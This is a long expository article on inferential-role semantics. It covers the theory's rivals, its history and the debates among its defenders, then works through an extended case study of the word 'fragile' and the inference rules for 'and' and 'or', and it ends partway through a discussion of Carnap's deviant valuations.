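# Inferential-role semantics: meaning as the inferences a word licenses

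## What the theory says and what it competes with

Inferential-role semantics is a theory in the philosophy of language and mind that says a word gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. These inferences cover which sentences lead to a sentence containing the word, which sentences follow from it, and which ones it rules out. Philosophers also call the view inferentialism and count it as one kind of conceptual-role semantics, a family of theories on which any part of a symbol's role in thought may contribute to its meaning. The theory also applies to concepts, the components of thought that words express.

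The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* uses "brother" as an example. Someone who understands the word is ready to infer "Sam is a brother" from "Sam is a male sibling", and "Sam has parents" from "Sam is a brother". A fuller list would include what the word rules out, such as Sam being anybody's sister. For an inferentialist, a complete list of this kind would give the meaning of "brother", and there would be no need to add a mental picture or hidden definition.

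Inferences hold between whole sentences, or between the claims people make with them, so nobody can infer anything from "brother" on its own. Defenders of the theory therefore start with sentences and treat a word's role as its stable contribution to the roles of the sentences that contain it.

The theory refines an older slogan, that the meaning of a word is its use. The slogan is too broad. Hammers have a use but no meaning, and the same is true of "um" and "abracadabra", which are more awkward cases for the slogan. Who uses a word, and where, can also change while its meaning stays the same. Inferentialists reply that the use that matters is use in inference.

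### Two theses

Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, separate two claims that are easily confused. The first is that an expression's role in inference determines its meaning, which explains what makes "brother" mean what it does. The second is that understanding an expression is knowing its role in inference, so a speaker must have mastered that role before we can credit her with the word.

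With "brother", a few obvious inferences seem to explain both where the word's meaning comes from and what it takes to understand it. The difference between the two questions is clearer if we suppose that every inference anyone could state in English helps to fix the meaning of every English word. That is at least a candidate account of where meanings come from, but it is hard to believe as an account of understanding, because a speaker would have to grasp the entire network of inferences before she understood anything. Murzi and Steinberger point out that her understanding of "measurable cardinal", a term from set theory, would then depend on her seeing that if Puck is a cat, Puck is an animal. The British philosopher Michael Dummett denied that one thesis could be true without the other, because he held that a theory of meaning has to be a theory of what speakers know when they understand.

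On the strongest reading of "determines", a word's meaning is its inferential role. That can't be right if "meaning" stands for what a word refers to, since people who talk about aardvarks are talking about animals, not inferences. On a weaker reading, words with the same role must have the same meaning, whatever sort of thing a meaning is. Greenberg and Harman (2006) say in *Conceptual Role Semantics* that their view does not commit them to identifying a symbol's meaning with its role, and the thesis about meaning needs only the weaker reading.

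### The referential alternative

The main rival is the referential theory, which says that words get their meanings from what they stand for. A name stands for its bearer, and "square" stands for a property. Rules of combination then determine the truth conditions of whole sentences, which are the circumstances in which they would be true. The theory uses these meanings to explain why inferences hold. For example, "Sam has parents" follows from "Sam is a brother" because nobody could have the property that "brother" stands for without having parents.

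Some referential theorists also explain what makes a symbol stand for something. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, the best-known defenders of informational semantics, appealed to lawlike correlations between things in the world and symbols in the mind. Chalmers (2021) gives a deliberately crude version in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, on which a mental symbol CAT refers to cats if cats typically cause it to occur. It follows that a creature could in principle have only one concept, as long as that concept had the right connection to the environment. An inferentialist has to deny this, because a role in inference consists of links to other concepts.

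The two sides disagree about what explains what, but Murzi and Steinberger think they need not disagree about what words refer to or when sentences are true. They distinguish semantics from metasemantics. Semantics assigns references and truth conditions to expressions and works out how the parts of a sentence contribute to the whole. Metasemantics explains why an expression has the reference or truth conditions it has. An inferentialist can accept an ordinary semantics and offer inferential roles as the metasemantic explanation.

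The word "and" shows how this could work. Suppose speakers follow two rules. The first lets them infer "A and B" from A together with B, and the second lets them infer A, and also B, from "A and B". Suppose too that the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Then the first rule ensures that "A and B" is true whenever both parts are true, and the second ensures that both parts are true whenever "A and B" is true. Together they give the textbook truth condition that "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true. A referential theorist would accept this condition, but the inferentialist adds that "and" has it because speakers follow the rules.

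Few inferentialists have taken this conciliatory position. By Chalmers's count, the large majority do not try to derive truth conditions from inferential roles. Ned Block, Hartry Field and Gilbert Harman, who did much to develop the theory, treat conceptual role and truth conditions as separate kinds of content. Paul Horwich thinks truth is too thin a notion to need such an explanation. On Chalmers's reading, Robert Brandom rejects truth-conditional content outright. Murzi and Steinberger describe him more mildly, as someone who explains "true" and "refers" by their role in making features of our practice explicit. Chalmers does want inferential roles to explain truth conditions. Anyone who shares that aim has to explain how links among thoughts could determine a relation between thoughts and the world, and "water" is the usual test case.

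### Why anyone would believe it

One argument for inferential-role semantics is that a mental image or abstract object behind a word can't explain its meaning. A written word is by itself only a mark, which could have meant something else or nothing, and an image has the same problem. An image of a boy next to his sister could serve equally well for "brother", "child" or "family", so something would have to make it stand for one of these and not the others. The image would also have to bear on how people should use the word in an indefinite number of new cases, which is what seemed mysterious about the mark. Ludwig Wittgenstein concluded that anything accompanying a sign would for us "just be another sign". A role in inference avoids this difficulty because it is something people do with the mark rather than something that accompanies it.

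Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, similarly asks what distinguishes "cat", which means something, from "glurg", which does not. His answer is that "cat" plays a certain causal role in people's reasoning, while "glurg" plays none. He thinks that answering instead that sentences with "cat" have truth conditions only postpones the question, because we would still need to explain what gives them truth conditions when sentences with "glurg" lack them.

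The same regress threatens accounts of understanding. Suppose that knowing what "Snow is white" means is knowing that it is true if and only if snow is white. Block borrows Harman's reply that the speaker must then represent to herself that snow is white, presumably in some system of symbols, and those symbols need a theory of meaning too. On Block's account, the regress stops because knowing a word's meaning consists in the word functioning in a certain way in one's thinking.

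This argument counts against treating meanings as unexplained, but much less against Fodor or Dretske, who agree that marks have no meaning in themselves and offer a causal explanation of their own. Block does not fault the standard truth-conditional theories for leaving his question open, since he thinks they were meant to explain something else, mostly how the meanings of words combine into the meanings of sentences.

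Another motive comes from a puzzle that goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" stand for the same substance, yet a person who knows both expressions can accept "Table salt dissolves" and refuse to accept "Sodium chloride dissolves" without being irrational. If the meaning of each expression were just the substance it stands for, the two sentences would mean the same and her attitude would be hard to explain. Inferentialists explain it by the expressions' different roles in inference. A chemistry student infers from "this is sodium chloride" that it contains chlorine, while a cook infers from "this is table salt" that it can go in the soup.

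The puzzle challenges the view that meaning is only reference, but reference could still be part of meaning. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, defends a mixed theory of this kind, in which "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" share an external factor but differ in an internal one. A committed referential theorist could also grant that people draw different inferences from the two salt sentences, but attribute this to their beliefs rather than to what the sentences mean.

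The argument that has persuaded most people concerns words such as "and", "or" and "if". Cats can cause thoughts about cats, but it is hard to think of anything in a speaker's surroundings that could be correlated with "if". A referential theorist can still assign "and" a semantic value, such as the table that yields "true" when both parts are true and "false" otherwise, but this doesn't explain what connects a speaker's word with that table rather than another. Paul Boghossian, whom Murzi and Steinberger quote, can think of nothing that would make a speaker's "and" mean conjunction except her readiness to use it by certain rules, most plausibly the two given above. This gives inferentialists an advantage with logical words. Informational semanticists have their own favourite examples in "red", "square" and proper names, for which a direct link to the world looks natural. Someone impressed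 by both sets of examples could be an inferentialist about logical words only, so extending the theory to a whole language takes further argument.

### Where its defenders divide

People who accept all of this can still hold very different theories.

Versions of the theory differ over whether language or thought comes first. On language-first versions, such as those of Dummett and Wilfrid Sellars, mastery of public words comes before possession of concepts, or at least of sophisticated ones. On thought-first versions, concepts have their roles in a person's thinking, and words get their meanings from the thoughts they express. Harman takes the thought-first side in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics* (1987). He holds that the basic use of symbols is in calculation, such as adding a column of figures, and that telling someone else the total is a separate use. Brandom thinks that language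 and thought need to be explained together.

Short-armed roles stop at the thinker's boundary, while long-armed roles include links to things in the world, such as the red objects a person sees when she judges that something is red. Block introduced the two labels to contrast his view with Harman's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a role as short-armed only if it leaves out perception and action altogether, whereas Block's short-armed roles include sensory input and bodily movement as far as the skin.

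A word's role consists of the inferences that speakers make or tend to make on dispositional versions of the theory, and of the inferences they may or ought to make on normative versions. Block raised this choice in 1986, said that as far as he knew nobody had discussed it, and declined to choose.

Inferentialists also disagree about how much of the language a word's meaning depends on. Holists say it depends on the whole language, while molecularists say it depends on a limited group of connected words, such as "mother", "father" and "child". Inferentialists cannot be atomists, who hold that a word's meaning depends on no other words. Molecularists must explain which inferences determine meaning, and many appeal to analytic inferences, which are valid by virtue of meaning alone.

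Most of these choices are independent, so an objection that refutes one version may not apply to another. Harman's and Chalmers's theories are both thought-first, but Harman's is long-armed, while Chalmers's is short-armed and molecular.

### A short history

The origin of inferential-role semantics is disputed. The usual account begins with Wittgenstein, who wrote that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language", and continues with Sellars, whose paper "Inference and Meaning" appeared in 1953. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows this account and says that Sellars was "arguably" the first to put inference explicitly at the centre of the theory of meaning. Chalmers instead credits Rudolf Carnap, who proposed in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934) that one may choose rules of inference freely and that the choice then determines what the logical symbols mean. Chalmers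 describes Sellars's paper as largely a response to Carnap's theses of two decades earlier. The dates support his view, as does the fact that Sellars was answering Carnap. Sellars's own contribution was to insist that inferences which depend on non-logical words are just as essential to meaning.

Block credits the later revival mainly to Harman, who followed Sellars, and to Field. In 1977 Field gave the notion of a role a precise definition in terms of conditional probability, the confidence a person has in one sentence given another. Two sentences A and B have the same role for her if and only if

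P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C.

Making the definition precise also made it less realistic. Harman calculated that a reasoner who updated her beliefs in this way on thirty pieces of evidence would need to track about a billion probabilities, so nobody can actually reason much like this. Block also objected that the definition leaves out the thinking that produces new hypotheses.

Block's 1986 paper combined short-armed roles with a separate account of reference, and he admitted that the result was "more of a framework for a theory than a theory". He also noted that cognitive scientists had developed much the same idea under the name "procedural semantics", and that they and the philosophers did not cite each other. In contrast to Block's psychological approach, Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) starts from the public practice of making assertions and drawing inferences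 from them. Brandom gives the roles a normative reading and applies the account to language as a whole. Murzi and Steinberger call his perhaps the most fully worked-out version of inferentialism about all of language.

Soon afterwards, by Chalmers's account, the wider effort to explain in natural terms how thoughts can be about things stalled for about twenty years, because no single theory worked for every kind of thought. Causal theories worked well for perception and badly for concepts like democracy, and inferential theories had the reverse problem. Philosophers have recently revived the effort by using one theory for perception and another for the more complex concepts built on it. Chalmers would use inferentialism for the more complex concepts.

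## "Fragile": the inferential role of an everyday word

The inferential role of "brother" fits into a few lines. "Fragile" takes more room, and most of the inferences in its role have exceptions.

Suppose Ada says that a vase is fragile. Her grounds might be that it is made of thin glass, that another vase from the same set shattered when a cat knocked it over, or that the shop assistant told her to be careful with it. None of these proves that the vase is fragile, since manufacturers can toughen thin glass and shop assistants can be overcautious.

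Several things follow from Ada's remark that the vase is fragile. The vase would break if someone dropped it on a stone floor, it would probably crack under a pile of books, and if it has already survived a fall, something probably cushioned it. Ada can't go on to say that the vase is as tough as an iron pot, but she can say that it is two thousand years old, because fragile things can last a long time in museums.

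Ada will also act on her judgement, for example by wrapping the vase in newspaper and carrying it with both hands. Inferentialists who include such steps in a word's role call them exit moves, because they lead from judgement to action. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, illustrates their importance with a skater who may insist that the ice will bear weight, but shows that he has doubts if he keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. Similarly, if Ada called the vase fragile and then threw it into the boot of her car, her friends would wonder whether she had understood the word.

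They might also wonder what she wanted. Someone looking for a plate to smash at a wedding will treat "it is fragile" as a reason to throw it. So Ada's careful packing may result from the inference that the vase would break if dropped, combined with her wish to keep it in one piece, rather than from a separate part of the role of "fragile".

### Ryle's inference tickets

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that explaining the logic of a concept meant taking the propositions that contain it and showing "what propositions follow from them and from what propositions they follow", as well as which other propositions they are consistent with. This is close to a definition of inferential role, although Ryle did not use the term.

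Ryle called words such as "brittle" and "soluble" dispositional. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if something struck or strained it. A thing can have a disposition without ever displaying it, so a brittle glass may never shatter.

Ryle's account of such statements starts from scientific laws. Someone who knows that longer pendulums swing more slowly can look at two unfamiliar pendulums and work out which will be slower. Ryle compared the law to a season ticket for inferences, because it entitles her to move from one statement of fact to another as often as she likes. In his view, a student who can only recite a law does not know it.

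"This vase is fragile" is about one vase, so it is not a law, but people use it much as they use laws. *The Concept of Mind* describes dispositional statements as "inference-tickets" for predicting, explaining and changing what things do, and for working out what they did in the past. The ticket for the vase lets Ada infer "the vase is in pieces" from "the cat has knocked the vase over". She can also use it to explain the pieces on the floor, or to prevent the breakage by moving the vase to a lower shelf. A ticket is a permission, so the metaphor suits normative versions of inferentialism better than dispositional ones.

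Ryle argued against the view that a true statement must report something that exists or happens. On this view, "this wire conducts electricity" is true of a wire lying in a drawer only if something hidden is going on in it. Ryle compared this to thinking that an inference needs rails to run on. He replied that people often know that a wire conducts without having discovered any hidden process. Moreover, his opponents have to infer the hidden process from the success of ordinary inferences, and by their own standard that inference would need rails too.

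The regress is a good reason to deny that every inference needs further support, but it does not show that there is nothing in the glass to discover. Glass breaks easily because of its rigid structure and the tiny flaws in its surface. David Armstrong argued in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) that ascribing a disposition to a thing already implies that it has some underlying state of this kind. An inferentialist can accept that the flaws explain why Ada's ticket is reliable. But people used "fragile" competently for centuries before anyone knew about the flaws, so understanding the word can't require knowing about them.

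The tickets also have limits, which Ryle illustrated with "he knows French". Roughly, it means that he will respond sensibly if someone addresses him in French or hands him a French newspaper. But nobody withdraws the claim if he fails to respond while asleep, drunk or in a panic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* therefore calls the tickets "pro tanto and occasion-sensitive", meaning that they support a conclusion without guaranteeing it and what they permit varies with the circumstances.

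The encyclopedia also argues against the common reading of Ryle as wanting to translate dispositional statements into lists of conditionals. Some dispositions show themselves in too many ways for such a list to be complete. Ryle wrote that when we call a thing hard, we mean that it would resist deformation, but also that it would make a sharp sound if struck, that bouncy things would bounce off it, "and so on indefinitely". He treated "brittle" as one of the simple cases, where the disposition shows itself in more or less one way. "Fragile" is less simple, since fragile things can tear or crumble as well as shatter.

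### Carnap and the burnt match

Rudolf Carnap had tried to find exact rules for these words a decade earlier. "Fragile" is on the list of disposition terms that Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning* (1936), discusses, though he worked through "soluble in water" instead. The obvious definition is that a thing x is soluble if and only if, whenever it is put into water, it dissolves:

Soluble(x) ≡ for every time t, (InWater(x, t) ⊃ Dissolves(x, t)).

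The sign ⊃ is the "if … then" of elementary logic, which yields a true sentence whenever the "if" part is false. Carnap's example was a wooden match that he had completely burnt the day before and that had never been in water. For this match the "if" part is always false, so the definition makes the match soluble. By the same reasoning, an anvil that nobody ever drops would be fragile.

Carnap concluded that no definition in these terms would work, and he proposed what he called a reduction sentence:

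For every x and t, InWater(x, t) ⊃ (Soluble(x) ≡ Dissolves(x, t)).

In other words, if a thing is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The test now comes first, so the sentence implies nothing about the solubility of things that are never put into water. An inferentialist would see two rules here, one leading from "it went into the water and dissolved" to "it is soluble", and the other from "it went into the water and did not dissolve" to "it is not soluble".

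This avoids the wrong answer about the match by leaving its solubility undecided. Carnap said that he could rightly call the match insoluble because it was made of wood, but he would need further rules or laws about wood to get that result. He accepted that a word may need several reduction sentences. For example, physicists can measure an electric current by the heat it produces, by the movement of a magnetic needle, or by the silver it separates from a solution. If all these tests govern "current", they jointly imply that a certain movement of the needle goes with a certain quantity of silver. That is a claim about the world that doesn't contain the word "current", so rules that introduce a word can commit its users to matters of fact.

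A reduction sentence for "fragile" gives bad results even for things that undergo the test. Suppose a vase falls off a table in its padded box on Monday and survives, then falls without the box on Tuesday and breaks. By the rule, Monday's fall shows that the vase is not fragile and Tuesday's shows that it is. If fragility can change from day to day, the contradiction disappears, but the answer for Monday is still wrong, because the vase was fragile that day and the box protected it.

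### Sellars on what would happen

Carnap's formulas describe what happens when things fall or get wet, but Ada's remark is also about what would happen. Wilfrid Sellars thought this "would" showed something about the meaning of all descriptive words. According to Brandom's *Pragmatism, Inferentialism, and Modality* (2006), Sellars traced his break with traditional empiricism to his time at Oxford in the 1930s. He had been wondering what kind of content the ideas of logical necessity, causal necessity and obligation have, and he came to think that a concept's primary feature was its role in reasoning.

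His argument uses material inferences, which are good because of what their non-logical words mean. *Sellars on Modality* (Heyndels, 2023) gives the example "This is gold, so this is malleable". Replacing "gold" with "zinc" makes the inference bad, because zinc is not malleable at most temperatures. A formally valid inference would remain valid under any such replacement.

Carnap had allowed for both kinds of rules in *The Logical Syntax of Language*. His L-rules were logical, while his P-rules corresponded to physical laws and so to material inferences. He thought the choice to include P-rules in a constructed language was a matter of convenience. Sellars replied in "Inference and Meaning" that a natural language can't do without them.

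The argument is roughly that someone who says "if it were dropped, it would break" about a vase is saying that, for this vase, one may infer "it breaks" from "it is dropped". This is a material rule of inference because it depends on what "dropped" and "breaks" mean. The speaker is not reporting a fall, since people say this about vases that nobody ever drops. Nor does the conditional follow from a record of past falls, since every vase in the record might have broken by luck.

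Sellars linked conditionals to meaning by holding that descriptive words "describe at all, rather than merely label" only because they place things among implications. Suppose a removal firm's staff put red stickers on some boxes, but nothing follows from a sticker about what would happen to a box or how anyone should treat it. The stickers would sort the boxes into two groups without describing the contents as fragile or as anything else. Sellars concluded that material rules "are as essential as formal rules to the meaning of descriptive terms".

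The sticker case supports the claim that a descriptive word needs some material inferences, but it doesn't show which ones. A person could surely know what "gold" means without having heard that gold is malleable.

Sellars also had to deal with the fact that "if it were dropped, it would break" is about a vase and mentions neither words nor speakers. He answered by distinguishing what a speaker asserts from what she conveys. Someone who says "The sky is clear" asserts something about the weather and conveys that she believes it. Similarly, someone who says what must or would happen conveys a rule about inference without asserting that there is one. For "it is necessary that a red square is a square", the rule is that a person who has asserted "x is a red square" may assert "x is a square" and may not deny it.

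Heyndels considers this promising but too sketchy. Sellars never worked out in detail which rule goes with which kind of sentence. He also described assertion as producing an instance of a sentence, which doesn't distinguish asserting something from merely uttering it. Heyndels points out that Sellars had a second account of necessity, in terms of possible worlds, and suggests that the rules explain what such sentences convey while the possible worlds explain what they assert.

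That suggestion would make Sellars's position more consistent, but it would also weaken the case for inferentialism. A remark often conveys things that are not part of what its words mean. "The sky is clear" conveys that the speaker believes this, but the speaker's belief is not part of the meaning of "sky". So the distinction answers an objection to the rules but doesn't show that they fix meaning. To show that, Sellars has to rely on the contrast between describing and labelling.

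### Is there a hidden premise?

The opposing view is that words like "gold" and "fragile" never make an inference good. When Ada reasons "it is fragile and I dropped it, so it is broken", she relies on a premise too obvious to mention, that fragile things break when dropped. This premise is an ordinary belief about the world, and with it her inference is valid by logic alone. The view needs only one kind of validity, and it explains why someone who doubts the conclusion might reply that not all fragile things break when dropped.

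One reply draws on Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises and asks why he should accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise linking them to the conclusion, but the tortoise accepts that too and asks again. Adding premises never gets him to the conclusion, so at some point a reasoner has to follow a rule. But that rule could be purely formal, such as the rule for "if", so the dialogue is not much help to Sellars.

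The hidden premise has to cover what would happen to things that nobody drops if they were dropped. Suppose every cup that anyone ever drops in Ada's kitchen breaks, but only because nobody ever drops the steel ones. Then "every cup dropped in Ada's kitchen breaks" is true, but it gives no reason to think that a steel cup would break if Ada dropped it there. Sellars could say that a premise that covers undropped things is just a material rule in the form of a sentence. His opponents could say that it states a law of nature, which would hold even if nobody reasoned in accordance with it, but neither reply seems decisive.

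Exceptions are another problem for the hidden premise. "All fragile things break when people drop them" is false, because a well-packed glass can survive being dropped. Adding "normally" makes the premise true, but then Ada's conclusion no longer follows by logic alone, because her case might not be normal. The premise was meant to make the inference formally valid, and the only premise that would do so is false. This removes the main attraction of the rival explanation, though it does not prove that the inference is good because of what "fragile" means.

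### Why no single conditional is enough

Exceptions also make dispositions hard to define. The simplest proposal is that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if someone dropped it. This gives the right answer for the anvil, which wouldn't break. But according to *Dispositions and Counterfactual* (2006), philosophers soon suspected that such definitions commit the "conditional fallacy", because making the "if" part true can interfere with the thing under investigation. One of the paper's examples is a theory on which I ought to believe whatever an ideal version of me would believe. My ideal self would believe "I am ideal", but it doesn't follow that I should.

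C. B. Martin published a case of this sort for dispositions in "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994). He imagined a device attached to a dead wire. If a conductor touches the wire, the device detects the contact and instantly makes the wire live. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead until then. If the device is reversed, a live wire goes dead as soon as anything touches it. Philosophers call dispositions that vanish or appear in this way "finkish".

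David Lewis gave a version with a glass in "Finkish Dispositions" (1997). A sorcerer watches over a fragile glass he is fond of. If anything strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough. The glass has exactly the same structure as the others from its production line, so it is as fragile as they are, but it would not break if struck.

Lewis proposed a repair on which, roughly, a thing is fragile if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if something struck it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B together would cause it to break. An intrinsic property depends only on what the thing itself is like, so for a glass, B would be some feature of its internal structure. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile on this definition because it would break if it kept its structure, and only the spell would take that structure away.

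The repair doesn't cover an older example, the packed glass. A glass dropped in padding keeps the same structure all the way to the floor and still doesn't break. Alexander Bird made the general point with poisons in "Dispositions and Antidotes" (1998). A person who swallows a lethal poison and then takes an antidote may survive, even though the poison hasn't changed, because the antidote interferes with the process that leads from the dose to death.

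Other things would break if struck even though they are not fragile. Lewis discussed a polystyrene dish that makes a distinctive noise when struck. A man who hates polystyrene hears the noise, comes running and tears the dish apart.

Adding "without any padding" to the definition deals with the packed glass, but not with a glass that lands on a thick carpet or one that a waiter catches just above the floor. Adding "in ordinary conditions" doesn't rule out even the packed glass, because it is ordinary for a glass to spend much of its time in padding.

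### Rules with exceptions

These examples are a problem for any inferentialist who wants exact rules. Suppose the role of "fragile" contained a strict rule for inferring "it breaks" from "it is fragile" and "it is dropped". A speaker who saw a packed glass survive a fall would then have to conclude that it was not fragile, and no competent speaker does. The rule can't be a strict one with a complete list of exceptions, because nobody has learned such a list. Weakening the conclusion to "it will break unless something stops it" may leave it meaning no more than "it will break unless it doesn't".

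Many inferentialists reply that the inference was always defeasible, not strict. It is good as it stands but can become bad when a further premise is added. Brandom gives an example in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). If I strike this dry, well-made match, it will light. It won't light if I strike it in a very strong electromagnetic field, unless it is inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps such fields out. Even in the cage, it won't light if someone has pumped the oxygen out of the room.

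Each addition reverses the conclusion, and the series has no obvious end. Yet people who strike a match and expect a flame are reasoning well, without having to check for magnets first. On this view, someone who understands "fragile" makes the ordinary inference by default, without having a complete rule, and recognises that padding matters to it but the colour of the box does not.

An inference that allows exceptions can still be wrong, because people don't let an unknown exception excuse every failure. If a glass survives one fall in a padded box, people still call it fragile, because the box protected it. If it survives ten falls onto a bare stone floor, they stop calling it fragile unless someone can say what protected it.

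### A model with four sentences

Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom developed a formal theory of such inferences in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). As Allen (2026) summarises it in *Elenchus*, the theory starts from a "material base", which consists of some simple sentences and a list of the good implications among them. An implication can have several premises and conclusions. It is good when a person can't coherently assert all the premises while denying all the conclusions.

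The base has to meet only one condition, which Hlobil and Brandom call Containment. An implication is good whenever the same sentence appears on both sides, because nobody can coherently assert and deny the same thing. They do not require that a good implication stay good when someone adds premises.

A small model for "fragile" needs four sentences about Ada's vase:

- F: The vase is fragile.
- D: The vase is dropped (from a table onto a stone floor).
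- P: The vase is padded.
- B: The vase breaks.

Each side of an implication can contain any selection of these sentences, including none, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible implications. Containment makes 175 of them good. That leaves 81, and it is reasonable to count five of these as good, writing |~ for "is a good reason for":

- F, D |~ B
- F, D |~ B, P
- D, B |~ F
- D, B, P |~ F
- D, B |~ F, P

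F, D |~ B means that a person who accepts that the vase is fragile and that someone dropped it can't coherently deny that it broke. The version with P among the conclusions means that a person who accepts the same premises can't coherently deny both that the vase broke and that it was padded. The other three implications go from the fact that the vase broke when dropped to the conclusion that it is fragile. F, D, P |~ B is not on the list, so adding the premise that the vase was padded turns a good implication into a bad one.

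Hlobil and Brandom use the idea of an implication's range of robustness, which consists of the additions that leave it good. In symbols, the range of an implication from Γ to Δ contains every pair (X, Y) for which

Γ, X |~ Δ, Y is good,

where X is what someone adds to the premises and Y is what she adds to the conclusions. For F, D |~ B there are again 256 possible additions. Only eight of them spoil it, and all eight amount to adding "padded" as a premise, with or without repeating sentences that are already there.

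The role of "fragile" has two parts, its range as a lone premise and its range as a lone conclusion. "Fragile" doesn't make a good implication by itself in either position, so each range here contains the additions that would produce one. The table leaves out repetitions and anything that is good only because of Containment.

| Use of "fragile" | Added premises | Added conclusions |
|---|---|---|
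| As a premise | dropped | breaks |
| As a premise | dropped | breaks, padded |
| As a conclusion | dropped, breaks | none |
| As a conclusion | dropped, breaks, padded | none |
| As a conclusion | dropped, breaks | padded |

If a fragile vase is padded, we can't infer that it will break when dropped. But if it does break, we can still infer that it was fragile, and if anything the padding makes the break better evidence. The simple definition of a fragile thing as one that would break if dropped misses this difference.

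Two sentences have the same role in the model if their ranges match both as premises and as conclusions. This resembles Field's definition, but uses good and bad implications instead of degrees of confidence. If a fifth sentence, "The vase is easily broken", had the same pattern of implications as F, the two would count as having the same meaning.

The model also shows how a conditional can express an inference. Under Hlobil and Brandom's rule for "if", premises imply "if D, then B" exactly when those premises together with D imply B. So "the vase is fragile" implies "if the vase is dropped, it breaks", because F, D |~ B is good. "The vase is fragile and padded" does not imply this conditional. As Allen notes, adding logical words in this way creates no new implications among the original sentences. The conditional lets people state an inference they were already entitled to make, which is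 close to Sellars's view of "would".

However, chaining good inferences can produce a bad one. "The vase is fragile" implies the conditional "if it is dropped, it breaks", and that conditional, together with "dropped" and "padded", implies "breaks" by ordinary logic. Joining the two steps would give F, D, P |~ B, which is a bad inference. Anyone who drew the conditional from "fragile" and then forgot where it came from could end up expecting a padded vase to break.

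The list of good implications is an input to the model, so the model can't explain why padding makes a difference. It also doesn't separate what "fragile" means from what people believe about vases. Someone who thought padding was useless would add F, D, P |~ B to the list. In the model, she would then mean something different by "fragile", though it seems more natural to say that she means the same as everyone else and is wrong about padding.

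## "And" and "tonk": when rules succeed or fail in fixing a meaning

Unlike almost all useful rules for "fragile", the rules for "and" have no exceptions, and they fit on two lines. If inferential roles determine the meanings of any words, they should do so for logical words, so both defenders and critics of the theory have spent much of their time on logical words.

### The rules for "and"

The German logician Gerhard Gentzen published the standard rules in 1934, as part of a system called natural deduction. Each logical word has introduction rules, for inferring a sentence that contains it, and elimination rules, for inferring other sentences from that one. The familiar rules for "and" are of both kinds:

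- Introduction: from A together with B, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A; and from "A and B", infer B.

Rules preserve truth if they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If these rules preserve truth and every sentence is either true or false, they settle each row of the usual truth table for "and". When A and B are both true, the introduction rule makes "A and B" true. When B is false, "A and B" must be false, because otherwise the elimination rule would lead from a true sentence to a false one. The same argument works when A is false.

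| A | B | "A and B" | Rule that settles the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | introduction |
| true | false | false | elimination, inferring B |
| false | true | false | elimination, inferring A |
| false | false | false | elimination, inferring either |

Michael Dummett, whom Murzi and Steinberger quote, warned that a result of this kind "cannot be assumed—it needs to be shown". For "and" the proof takes a few lines, but it relies on the premise that the rules preserve truth. *Inferential Roles and Truth* objects that inferentialists who want to derive truth conditions usually take this premise for granted. It holds that anyone who explains meaning by use needs the notion of truth anyway, and that this explains why the rules determine truth conditions. The premise is hard to doubt for "and", but some other rules do not preserve truth on any truth table.

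"And" suits the theory in other ways too. If Boghossian is right that only a readiness to use these rules could make a speaker's "and" mean conjunction, then her other beliefs about the world don't affect what she means by it, although they might affect what she means by "fragile". The rules also mention no other logical word, so someone could in principle learn "and" before "or". Dummett thought that speakers are entitled simply to stipulate that some rules of this kind are valid, because the rules seem to define the word. Whether this justifies anyone's reasoning is a further question.

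### Carnap's deviant valuations

In *Formalization of Logic* (1943), Rudolf Carnap showed that the usual rules for "or" and "not" do less than the rules for "and". They are:

- "Or" introduction: from A, infer "A or B"; and from B, infer "A or B".
- "Or" elimination: if C follows from A, and C also follows from B, then infer C from "A or B".
- "Not" introduction: if A leads to a contradiction, infer "not A".
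- "Not" elimination: if "not A" leads to a contradiction, infer A.

These are single-conclusion rules, because each inference ends in one sentence. Together with the rules for "and" and "if", they let us prove everything the truth tables make valid and nothing else. It is natural to conclude that they determine the truth tables.

To test this, we consider a valuation, which assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, however complex. We require only that no argument we can derive with the rules has true premises and a false conclusion. We don't assume that the valuation follows the truth tables, since we want to know whether the rules force it to.

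One valuation that passes counts every sentence as true, including both "it is raining" and "it is not raining". It passes because no argument can lead to a falsehood when no sentence is false.

Paseau (2019), in *Inferentialism and Meaning Underdetermination*, works through Carnap's more interesting example, in which a sentence counts as true if it is a theorem (provable from no premises) and false otherwise. Let p be "It is raining in Cardiff" and q be "It is raining in Lima".

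| Sentence | Is it a theorem? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | no | false |
| q | no | false |
| not p | no | false |
| p or q | no | false |
| p or not p | yes | true |

We can't work out the weather in Cardiff by logic alone, so neither p nor "not p" is a theorem, but "p or not p" is. So p and "not p" are both false here, while "p or not p" is true. No truth table for "or" fits this, not even an unusual one, because "p or q" and "p or not p" both have two false parts but differ in truth value.

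Nevertheless, no argument that the rules allow leads from truth to falsehood on this valuation. Suppose the premises of such an argument are all true. Then they are theorems, and joining their proofs to the argument gives a proof of the conclusion from no premises. So the conclusion is also a theorem and counts as true.

The valuation is compatible with "or" elimination, the rule that if C follows from each part of an "or" sentence, C follows from the whole. The rule doesn't require one of the parts to be true whenever the whole is. Any C that follows from both p and "not p" is a theorem, so it is already true. "And" still behaves normally, since "A and B" is a theorem exactly when A and B are both theorems.

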